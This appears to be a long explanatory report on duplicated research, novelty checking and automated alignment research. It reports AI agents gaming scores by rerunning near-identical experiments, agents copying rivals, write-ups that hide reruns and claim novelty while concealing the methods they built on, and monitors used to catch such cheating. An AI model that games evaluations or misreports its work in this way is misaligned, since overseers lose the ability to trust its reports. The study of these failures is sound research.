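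It also helps to ask for the closest earlier work instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A paper could then say, "The closest work we found is Castellano and Wu, who tested chat assistants; we test coding agents." Unlike "Nobody has tested agents that know about the monitor," this gives readers something to check, and they can decide whether the difference is important.

### Human papers overlap too

People also repeat earlier work, and all 50 documents in Gupta and Pruthi's study were AI-written. The study therefore cannot show whether human proposals would have done better if examined with the same suspicion.

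RINoBench allows a rough comparison with human work. Of its 1,381 ideas from human papers, 374 (27%) scored 1 or 2, meaning that reviewers saw nothing new or only a minor variation on existing work. Another 436 (32%) scored 3, a level that includes new combinations of known approaches. Gupta and Pruthi found similar shares among AI-written documents, with 36% scoring 4 or 5 on their reversed scale, including unconfirmed cases, and 32% partly overlapping with existing work.

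The similarity may be a coincidence. The ICLR reviewers were rating significance as well as novelty, and nobody had told them to look for copying. A "minor variation" may also differ more from earlier work than a step-by-step match does. Schopf and Färber excluded papers on which reviewers disagreed by more than one point, so the 27% may not hold for all submissions.

Reviewers often accept some overlap. Liu and colleagues collected 160 ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023 for which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already established one of the contributions. The conference accepted 62 of them and rejected 96, and the outcome of the other two is unknown. Some of the reviewers may have been wrong, but a paper can also be worth publishing for its other contributions. The sample contains only disputed papers, so it doesn't show how common such overlaps are.

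Whether a paper credits its sources is a separate issue from whether its idea is new. A human-written paper that builds on an earlier method normally cites it, so readers can see what has changed. The AI-written documents that Gupta and Pruthi examined did not acknowledge the sources that the experts found. Human authors sometimes omit sources too, but neither RINoBench nor the ICLR disputes show how often.

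A fair comparison would mix human and AI proposals, hide their origin, and tell experts to presume that all of them were copied. Until someone runs this comparison, the 24% figure doesn't show that AI systems repeat earlier work more often than people do. It is still a good reason to search for the sources of an AI-generated idea before working on it.

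## Duplicated work and scooping

A team that misses earlier work may spend months on a question that someone has already answered. Repeating research can still be worthwhile, depending on whether the team meant to do it and whether anyone learns from comparing the two studies.

Deliberate replication tests whether a result holds up. If another team reruns Castellano and Wu's experiment with a newer coding agent, readers learn something whether or not the result changes. The team can't be scooped, because it states in its paper whose work it is repeating and doesn't claim to be first.

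In simultaneous discovery, two teams reach the same result before either could have read the other's paper. Several groups of physicists proposed the Higgs mechanism this way. Independent agreement makes a result more credible, but the team that publishes second may lose the credit, which researchers call being scooped. A conference's concurrent-work rule protects the second team's chance of acceptance but not its claim to be first.

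*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that so many people now work in the field that they are bound to study the same problems and invent similar methods. Its worst case is two similar papers, with slightly different spins, appearing at around the same time. If neither paper mentions the other, readers get two unconnected claims instead of a replication. Many experiments also fail, and researchers seldom publish the failures. A literature search can't find unpublished failures, so one team after another may repeat the same failed experiment.

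### How often teams choose the same idea

A simple model shows what makes collisions common. Suppose n teams each choose one idea independently, and p is the chance that a team chooses a particular idea. Two teams both choose that idea with probability p². Adding this up over all the ideas, and multiplying by the number of pairs of teams, gives:

expected matching pairs = n(n − 1)/2 × Σp²

With 100 teams there are 4,950 pairs. If the teams choose among 1,000 equally likely ideas, the chance that a given pair matches (Σp²) is 0.001, so about 5 pairs match. Now suppose that ten of the same 1,000 ideas are popular, each with a 5% chance of being chosen by a given team, and the other 990 share the remaining 50% equally. Σp² rises to about 0.025, and about 125 pairs match.

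Counting pairs overstates the waste, because five teams with the same idea make ten pairs but only four unnecessary projects. In the even case, the 100 teams would cover about 95 different ideas. In the uneven case, they would cover about 59, so about 41 projects would repeat another team's idea.

The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of teams. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. If the range of ideas had stayed the same, twice as many projects would produce four times as many matching pairs. The actual increase is probably smaller, since new models and methods create new questions, and some of the extra papers report parts of the same study.

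### Better search, faster work

AI assistants can make duplicated work either less or more likely. A good search can reveal that someone has already done the work. But if many researchers ask the same few models what to work on, their choices could cluster around the most common suggestions, which would raise Σp², the probability that two researchers choose the same project. Assistants also speed up experiments, so a novelty check goes out of date sooner.

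The model can include time as well. Suppose 100 teams each carry out one six-month project at some point in a two-year period and post the paper as soon as they finish. Half of their choices fall on the ten popular ideas. If a matching project started at least six months earlier, its paper is already online. If the gap is shorter, there is no paper to find. Now suppose that AI tools let each team do two three-month projects instead:

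| | Matching pairs | Earlier paper already online | No paper to find yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 projects of six months | 125 | 70 | 55 |
| 200 projects of three months | 503 | 385 | 118 |

The pairs that a search could catch increase more than fivefold, so good search becomes much more valuable. The pairs that no search could catch also double, even though each check has to stay valid for only half as long. (These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that teams use the extra speed to do more projects.)

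A team that keeps working at its old speed while others speed up is more likely to be scooped. If there is a 2% chance each month that someone posts a matching paper, the risk over a six-month project is about 11%. If other teams double their output and the monthly chance rises to 4%, the risk is about 22%. Repeating the literature search every few weeks won't remove this risk, but it lets the team change course before finishing the project.

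In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one mathematician reports losing a moderate result to a group that had used AI, though it was hard to tell how much the AI had contributed. Another, who does not use AI, had seen collaborators' papers "killed by concurrent AI work" and no longer knew what to work on, apart from self-devised problems that do not appear in the literature. This respondent feared that someone would try to solve even those with a single prompt. These are individual accounts from a field with precisely stated open problems. AI may speed up experiments on coding agents less than it speeds up mathematics, because the experiments take computing time as well as an idea.

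### Do models suggest the same ideas?

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues measured how much one idea generator repeated itself. They had it write 4,000 rough ideas on each of several language-technology topics, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea. Only 200 of the 4,000 (5%) were not duplicates, and the generator eventually produced almost no new ones.

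If 100 teams each took one idea at random from 200 equally likely ones, about 25 pairs of teams would have the same idea. The number would be higher if the generator produced some ideas more often than others.

This test is directly about AI research, but its count of 200 may be too low. Each new idea had to differ from every earlier one, so accidental matches accumulate. If 1% of pairs of different ideas scored above 0.8, a new idea would have a 95% chance of matching at least one of 300 earlier ideas. Researchers would also give a model different papers and instructions, which should make its answers more varied. *Nova* (2024) reports 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas when a model plans a new literature search at each step, so some of the repetition comes from how people use a model.

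Switching to another model might not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real chats, collecting 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

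The requests were for things like metaphors and product descriptions, so the experiment provides little evidence about research ideas. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and format, and they found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but nobody collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

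Still, when they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 617 of the 750 answers gave only one metaphor each, and 85% of those compared time to a river. Two people who each received one of these answers at random would both get a river about 72% of the time (0.85²). If research suggestions were nearly as concentrated, researchers would very often receive the same idea.

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) combined five ways of generating research ideas, including versions of The AI Scientist, with five language models. Each run started from five related papers, and the prompts asked for novelty. They compared the spread of 219,655 ideas with that of human papers from the same research areas, measuring spread as the average distance between embeddings.

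The average distance between AI ideas was 0.554, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between human papers. Mixing models added little variety, since the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570. GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model, had the narrowest range of ideas, 11% below that of the human papers it was compared with. AI ideas were also closer to the starting papers (0.322) than was later human work that cited those papers (0.410).

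AI ideas covered a narrower range in 11 of the 12 fields, including computer science; mathematics was the exception. However, a 7.5% difference in average distance doesn't measure how many ideas coincide. Σp² depends on near-identical choices, which hardly affect an average over all pairs. The comparison is also between short proposals and finished papers by many different authors, whose wording may add to the human spread. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorted ideas by the kind of gap they identified and the kind of contribution they proposed, and also found a substantially narrower range for language models.

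Scoring ideas one at a time can't detect whether they repeat each other. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a thousand ideas could each look novel beside the existing literature and still follow a handful of templates. Experts could therefore rate Si and colleagues' AI ideas as more novel than human ones even though the generator kept repeating itself. The risk of duplication is especially high for a laboratory that runs many copies of one model. Anthropic's research agents, described in the next section, also tended to converge.

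### Are published papers becoming more alike?

Published papers show what researchers finally chose to work on, but they seldom show whether an AI assistant influenced the choice.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, but as a group they studied a narrower range of topics. The study suggests that AI draws scientists toward areas with plenty of data. That would be a different cause of narrowing from many people receiving the same suggestion from AI. The study doesn't cover AI research as a field, and much of the AI use it counts predates chatbots.

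*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI adoption with higher scores on both of its novelty measures. This is compatible with the finding that papers using AI together cover fewer topics, because each paper can still combine ideas in an unusual way. The 2026 study also notes that publication records don't reveal the use of AI for everyday help such as writing.

Research topics in computer science have been converging since before chatbots existed. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap in technical terms between pairs of papers, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became steadily more alike over the decade as the field concentrated on deep learning and generative AI, though the trend has slowed slightly since 2021. Topic diversity in physics and mathematics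 hardly changed.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, looked for close matches instead of measuring average overlap. They took 300 papers a year from each of eight fields, including machine learning, and compared each one with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. Because that number was fixed, growth in the literature could not by itself produce more matches. The average share of a paper's text that closely resembled a passage in recent work rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. With generic passages removed, the share in machine learning rose about 2.8-fold.

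The software found a citation between the two papers in only 5.3% of the matched pairs, so few authors seemed to know about the matching paper, though some may have known about it and not cited it. A language model classified 139 pairs from 2025 as expressing essentially the same scientific proposition, up from about 26 a year in 2015–2020. A proposition in one passage may not be a paper's main contribution, so 139 is not a count of duplicated projects.

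Both studies can be right, because a small number of very close matches has little effect on an average. The close matches matter more than the average for duplicated work. But the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so language models cannot have started it. Doron-Arad and Mossel do not claim to have found the main cause.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) split computer science preprints into two halves by how similar each abstract was to its nearest neighbour. After ChatGPT's release, the more similar half consistently showed more language-model use. AI may have made those abstracts alike, or people in crowded subfields may use it more, and either could happen without a model choosing the research question.

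### Counting duplicates directly

The organisers of AAAI-26, a large general AI conference, came closest to a direct count. They searched 22,423 submissions for papers that overlapped with each other or with submissions to nine other venues (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026, *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*). Software picked out pairs with similar titles and abstracts, GPT-5 compared the full texts, and people reviewed the worst cases. The organisers rejected 141 submissions and believe the true number of violations was much higher.

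Most of these cases involved papers with an author in common, because the organisers mainly checked such pairs. Some authors had submitted the same paper twice. Others had reworded it, sometimes renaming the algorithm but reporting identical results. Others had submitted two slightly different solutions to one problem, tested on the same data but not compared with each other. At least one paper in such a pair is wrong if both claim the best result, and the organisers call these "alternative universe" pairs.

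The organisers also compared 18,250 of the most similar pairs of papers with no shared author. GPT-5 found extensive overlap in 41 of them (0.2%) and in 298 of 16,770 pairs with a shared author (1.8%). People reviewed three of the four worst pairs without a shared author and rejected papers in all three.

Even those 41 pairs are not a count of simultaneous discoveries. GPT-5 was asked whether the papers were "malicious attempts" to get around the rules, and the second-highest score required signs of coordination. Papers from two honest teams with the same idea but different wording and data could therefore have received a low score. The organisers also found pairs that deserved rejection but had received only 2 out of 5 from GPT-5.

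A method from physics could find cases of independent duplication. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) maps papers by the later research connected to them through citations, and looks for pairs that are unusually close together. Of 80 highly cited candidates checked by hand, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries and 30 were findings that the same authors had spread over several papers. The method needs years of citations, so it isn't yet much use for studying papers written with current AI tools.

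Wagstaff and colleagues think that generative AI has probably contributed to the growth in overlapping submissions, since it can reword a paper in seconds, but they did not test this. No published study appears to isolate the effect of AI tools on duplicated research in machine learning, and nobody seems to have even counted duplicated projects in AI safety. A useful experiment would give some teams an AI assistant and others none, ask every team to choose a project, and count the matching choices in each group.

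### Caps on submissions

Several venues limited submissions in 2026, mainly to protect their reviewers and moderators. Since 1 October, arXiv has allowed each person two submissions a month in every field, and 闻乐 reports that a rejected submission still counts toward the limit. The rule was partly a response to thin papers and to "salami" papers, which divide one study into several. Gault (2026) writes in 404 Media that moderators were struggling to keep up. The cap has not yet reduced the total, and arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

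ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions for its 2027 conference, only one of which could lack a co-author qualified to review. The second limit was aimed at people who have never published at a major AI conference. The first affects very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The second could matter more, because about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR 2027 still received about 60,000 submissions, three times the previous year's number, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

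Submission caps can discourage authors from splitting one study into several papers, but they do little to prevent two teams from each submitting one paper on the same idea. arXiv's cap could make this duplication harder to detect, because a researcher who finishes a third paper in October has to wait until November to post it, and nobody else can find it in the meantime.

### Public lists and shared registers

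The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits authors to five submissions for 2027 and publishes the title, authors and full text of every submission online. The list contains 1,665 papers, up from about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Each submission also needs a video that explains "its innovations relative to prior work".

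STOC introduced the public list of submissions to encourage authors to submit finished papers and to let reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. Preventing duplication was not the aim, but the list lets a team discover overlapping work in November instead of waiting for the conference's decisions in February. Reviewers can also compare the submissions with each other.

A public submission comes too late to help someone who has already done the same project. It may also encourage secrecy earlier on. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, warns that authors may hold back preliminary results that others could extend, or use AI to extend them first. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), on the other hand, argues that researchers can't be scooped after they post on arXiv, because the community accepts the posting date as proof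 of who was first. The date protects credit for a finished result but not for the next experiment it suggests.

Preregistration makes a project visible earlier because researchers record their question and method before they run the experiment. The record remains even if the result is negative and they never write it up. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* reported in 2024 that the practice had not caught on in the field, despite a NeurIPS workshop devoted to it.

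A shared register of work in progress would go further by letting teams see who is working on what. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) tested a similar arrangement with AI agents that looked for patterns in cancer data. With the same computing budget, agents that had a shared archive and a directory of other agents explored a wider range of genes than isolated agents, which converged on a small set. An expert also rated the connected agents' findings as more novel and of higher quality. The connected agents could also build on each other's results, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing what others are doing.

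Competition for credit also makes people less willing to fill in a register. One of the young mathematicians was "afraid to share my ongoing work with people", and another planned to share less on social media, including preprints. A register could let teams protect their priority by depositing a sealed, dated description, but other teams can avoid duplicating the work only if the entry reveals at least the research question.

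Teams would also have to agree on what an entry entitles them to. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) describes how, for inventions, exclusive rights to follow up a discovery make duplicate searches less likely but also reduce competition, which can slow later discoveries. If a register let a team reserve "agents that know about the monitor" indefinitely, others might avoid an important safety question while that team did nothing. An entry that expired after a few months, or that only listed a contact, would prevent some duplication without giving anyone control of the topic.

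## Literature review inside automated alignment research

In automated alignment research, AI agents research how to make AI systems safe and well-behaved. The agents both write the literature review and act on it, and people may look closely only at the methods that score best. In August 2026, researchers working with Anthropic, which develops Claude, described one such system in detail in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). Its agents retrained small open-weight models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), power seeking, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured).

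### How Anthropic's system uses the literature

The agents worked on one kind of behaviour at a time:

1. Four "librarian" agents searched the web, read papers and wrote a shared survey. One covered safety training in general, one covered methods for the particular failure, one covered its causes and measurement, and one covered recent related work.
2. Five research agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each searched the web again and chose a method to try.
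3. Before testing the method, the agent wrote a short "mini-paper" about it, including a related-work section with at least five references. The agent could not change the mini-paper afterwards.
4. Two monitors, which were also language models, reviewed the plan. One read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or on a stronger model's answers. The other compared the code with the mini-paper.
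5. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip, and a separate program scored the result.
6. The agent posted its score and code to a forum and leaderboard that all five agents could read, so that they could build on each other's work instead of repeating it.

The research agents repeated steps 2 to 6 for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. They proposed 1,601 methods in total.

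The survey was more like a cookbook than a related-work section. Each entry described one method's main idea, when it should help, and the steps and settings needed to reproduce it. This is convenient for an agent about to run the method, but it can hide where a claim comes from. One published entry, which a research agent added during the sycophancy work, combines two preprints and a company's report into one recipe. Some of the steps appear to be the agent's own adaptation to sycophancy, but the entry does not separate them from the sources' findings.

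Chen and colleagues tested how much the literature helped by repeating the sycophancy work with parts of the system removed. The scores show how far the best method moved the model from its original behaviour towards a perfect score:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, literature review and internet | 23.3% |
| Literature review and internet, no forum | 17.1% |
| Forum and a prepared literature review, no internet | 29.4% |
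| Forum only | 20.7% |

Without the internet, adding a review raised the score by almost nine points. But each row in the table is a single run, and scores from repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than the gaps between rows. Agents with no review and no internet did nearly as well as those with everything, perhaps because Claude had learned the main sycophancy papers in training.

### Did anyone check the references?

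The 1,601 mini-papers each have at least five references, for a total of more than 8,000, although many of the papers must cite the same few works. As Chen and colleagues describe them, neither monitor had the job of looking up these references. The human researchers who contributed ideas to the same study faced a stricter check. Software confirmed that they had met the citation requirement, and a second expert reviewed each idea on criteria that included its "grounding in the cited work".

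At least one faulty reference got through, in the mini-paper for the agents' best deception method. It cites "Chua & Evans (2025), Behavioural Consistency Training", but the identifier belongs to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), which has no author called Evans. This would count as a hallucinated reference by Sakai and colleagues' test. The correct first author and wrong co-author match the pattern that Topaz and colleagues found when models answered from memory.

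The citation still supports the claim. The mini-paper describes the work as training a model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, which fairly describes what Chua and colleagues did. The identifier also leads to the right paper. The best human proposal for reducing deception cites the same paper with the correct name and year.

Another reference may have the opposite fault. A sycophancy mini-paper that Chen and colleagues present as representative cites "Bowman et al. (2022)", without a title, as motivation for training general dispositions instead of task-specific behaviour. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Bowman and others, but for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. If the agent meant that paper, the citation doesn't seem to fit the sentence.

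Two mini-papers are far too few to estimate an error rate. Still, developers could prevent the first kind of error with little effort, because all five agents share one survey. Software could check each work once, when it enters the survey, and agents could then cite it by number, as OpenScholar does.

These errors didn't affect the scores, which came from testing the retrained models, but they matter to people who want to know where a method came from or who rely on the related-work section to judge how much of it is new.

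### Results, and the comparison with human researchers

The system scored each method on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which heavily penalises a method that fails on any one benchmark. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

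Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents did not see during the work. These benchmarks came largely from published datasets, so Claude's training data may have included information about them. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

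The gains depended on having several benchmarks. When agents tried to improve scores on only one test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two others, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

Anthropic says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the evidence for this is weaker. Scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The capability check rejected a method only if the drop was larger than chance could plausibly explain, which with these sample sizes meant roughly 11 to 13 points.

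For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. The difference between the best proposals was smaller, and Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one.

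Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison between AI agents and human researchers, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. On deception, the best human and AI proposals used the same core mechanism, training the model to give its own honest answer whether or not the user applies pressure. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from repeated testing rather than from finding better ideas in the literature.

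In another experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents in both groups read the same kind of literature survey, so they all drew on human research. The experiment shows only that adding an individual researcher's suggestion to the survey made little difference.

### Agents that settle on one technique

The agents soon concentrated on a few published approaches. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other.

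The 98% figure refers to a broad family of methods, not to identical experiments. About three-quarters of the methods in the main sycophancy run also used activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals to push its answers in a chosen direction. Chen and colleagues loosely attribute the family to a 2023 paper by Wei and others, but the agents wrote in their deception mini-paper that Wei's team used "templated synthetic prompts" and contrasted this with using the model's own answers. Someone checking whether a sycophancy method is new would have to read the 2023 paper itself.

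Giving the agents different starting ideas made their methods more varied only briefly. In an experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Chen and colleagues gave five agents either five different human ideas or one shared idea. They sorted the resulting methods into eight families and measured variety in bits, where 0 means every method belongs to the same family and 3 means all eight families are equally common. The teams with different ideas began at 1.9 bits and those with a shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and both later fell to about 0.4 bits, which is roughly what a set would score if 92% of its methods belonged to one family and the rest to another.

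The forum was meant to limit duplication, but it could also increase imitation, because agents can see which approach is working best. Chen and colleagues report that the run without a forum scored lower, but they don't say whether its methods were more varied.

Another monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score through random variation.

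In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues also tried to make the agents more original by letting them test a method only if Claude Sonnet 5, searching the web for earlier work, rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Human ideas for the same failures scored 36 and 41, so even without the filter, the LLM judges rated the agents' winning methods about as novel as the human proposals.

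The design partly explains the rise. Claude Sonnet 5 judged which methods could go forward and was also one of the three models that gave the final novelty scores. Agents could resubmit rejected proposals without limit, so they may have learned to describe their methods in ways that made them seem novel to the judge. The judges had to search for earlier work and name the papers they compared, which is better than rating originality by impression, but LLM judges of novelty often disagree with experts.

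More novel methods were not consistently better. On the benchmarks, the filtered run did better than the ordinary one on sycophancy and about as well on power seeking. Chen and colleagues also tested the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and a judge scores the result. The novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse and barely improved on the original model.

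### Why a score makes novelty less important

If the goal is to make a model less sycophantic, a published technique that works is as useful as a new one. Trying an old method also wastes little time or money, since a test takes about half an hour of training and the agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run. A thorough search for earlier work could easily cost more than the experiment.

This stops being true when a team claims novelty, as the invented example from earlier sections shows. Suppose a team wants a monitor that catches 90% of cheating by coding agents on a fixed set of tests. It doesn't matter to the team whether Castellano and Wu have already used the same design. But if the team then writes that "nobody has tested agents that know about the monitor", a high score doesn't make that claim true.

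In Anthropic's most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It could create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri provided both the score that the agent was trying to raise and the final result, so this was a weaker test than the main experiment, which used held-out benchmarks.

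Researchers can also learn from earlier work about side effects that a score does not measure. The best human proposal for deception did not use preference optimisation because a 2024 paper had shown that it could backfire. In that paper, training on a small set of examples cut the rate at which a Llama model refused requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Nearly all of the agents' power-seeking methods used preference optimisation, but the benchmarks for that failure did not measure whether the model still refused harmful requests, so the scores would not have shown a similar drop.

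Scores also exist only for problems that someone already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare alignment failures may have no benchmark, and that their results may not extend to open-ended research. There, agents must decide for themselves what would count as an answer and what it adds to existing work.

### What reviewers found when the question was open-ended

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, computing time for experiments and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

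One question was about AI safety, and asked whether researchers could measure and control a language model's "persona" by changing its internal numbers. The other asked for a way to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate because the data have changed. The reviewers rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
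| Overall score (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the original authors' paper | 52 | 69 |

Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said that their early hypotheses resembled the ones the human teams had started with. In earlier trial runs, in which the model answered without reasoning first, the agents had only skimmed the literature. Even in the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues found that the final papers engaged only shallowly with earlier work. The agents may have found many relevant papers but made little use of them. A short reference list is only weak evidence of this, since a longer one can contain more padding.

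The TabPFN review shows why a novelty check has to compare methods in detail. The agent's paper recommended a detector that worked with any model. According to the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, one description of the detector matched a method by Guillory and others "exactly", while under another it was "a fraction" of a method by Pouget and others. The main text and the appendix contradicted each other, so Nguyen could not tell which earlier method the agent had used and asked for the detector to be presented as a baseline, not as a new contribution.

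The only part of the paper Nguyen considered original was the choice of internal signals to test. None of the signals worked, as Nguyen already knew from experience. The agent then concluded from a few failed attempts that no internal signal would help, which Nguyen called a "huge leap".

The personas paper was more original but still not good enough. Its reviewer, David Africa, thought the approach seemed new and knew of no published paper reporting one of its findings, that a model could adopt the style of a misaligned model without acting like one. But Africa objected that the agent had apparently picked the personality traits by hand, and suggested basing them on an established scheme from psychology or on an earlier paper. Better use of the literature would have improved the experiment as well as the related-work section.

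A model acting as an internal reviewer pointed out some of these problems. In its final review of the TabPFN paper, it called the method "off-the-shelf" and wrote that the paper largely confirmed what people already believed. But the agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of looking for a better idea.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Stephan Rabanser, a co-author of the human TabPFN paper, belonged to the core team that ran the study, and some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed all this and published the reviews. They also repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and again the agent made no novel contribution.

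### When the model already knows the answer

An unpublished paper is useful for this kind of test only until it becomes public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran into this problem in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

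GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper in training and could not search the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. This fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains from rerunning near-identical experiments. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

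The write-ups made the research look better than it was. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments to get lucky scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's did not mention it at all. Both models also exaggerated how new their methods were and barely acknowledged earlier work, even when their reasoning showed that they had based their methods on it.

The models had no internet access, so it was excusable that they missed papers published after their training. But their reasoning mentioned earlier methods they were using, while their write-ups made more of the work seem original. Better search would not have fixed that. A novelty checker could have found those sources by reading the models' reasoning as well as the write-up, instead of having to rediscover them.

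By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its write-up, but it had searched the provided code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments, and presented a different change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score.

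If a model already has the answer, a good result doesn't show that it can invent one, because it may have only recalled and coded an existing method. A bad result is still informative, because the model failed despite having help. Even the models that had information about SDPO did not match the original paper's score, which suggests to Owen and Bye that implementing an idea remains difficult, as does coming up with one.

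Prior knowledge is hard to rule out. Astra searched for the method by name, but a model that remembered only the main idea might leave no such trace. Blog posts and follow-up papers can also gradually spoil a test by describing parts of the method. Testers therefore need to compare each model's training dates with the paper's release, read the agent's reasoning, and keep finding new unpublished work.

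In ordinary research, by contrast, remembering SDPO is useful. An agent that wrote "we adapted SDPO and changed one step" would fail Epoch's test of originality, but its related-work section would be honest.

### Reading what the agents produce

Finding such problems takes a lot of reading. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs its own automated research, examined three projects in which four to six Claude agents worked in parallel. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. To inspect a run, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. A second model then judged how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched the researcher's intentions.

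In the first project, agents had to teach a model combinations of concepts without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. From the check-ins, the team learned about behaviour that the researcher had missed. One agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor's, and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit random variation in the score.

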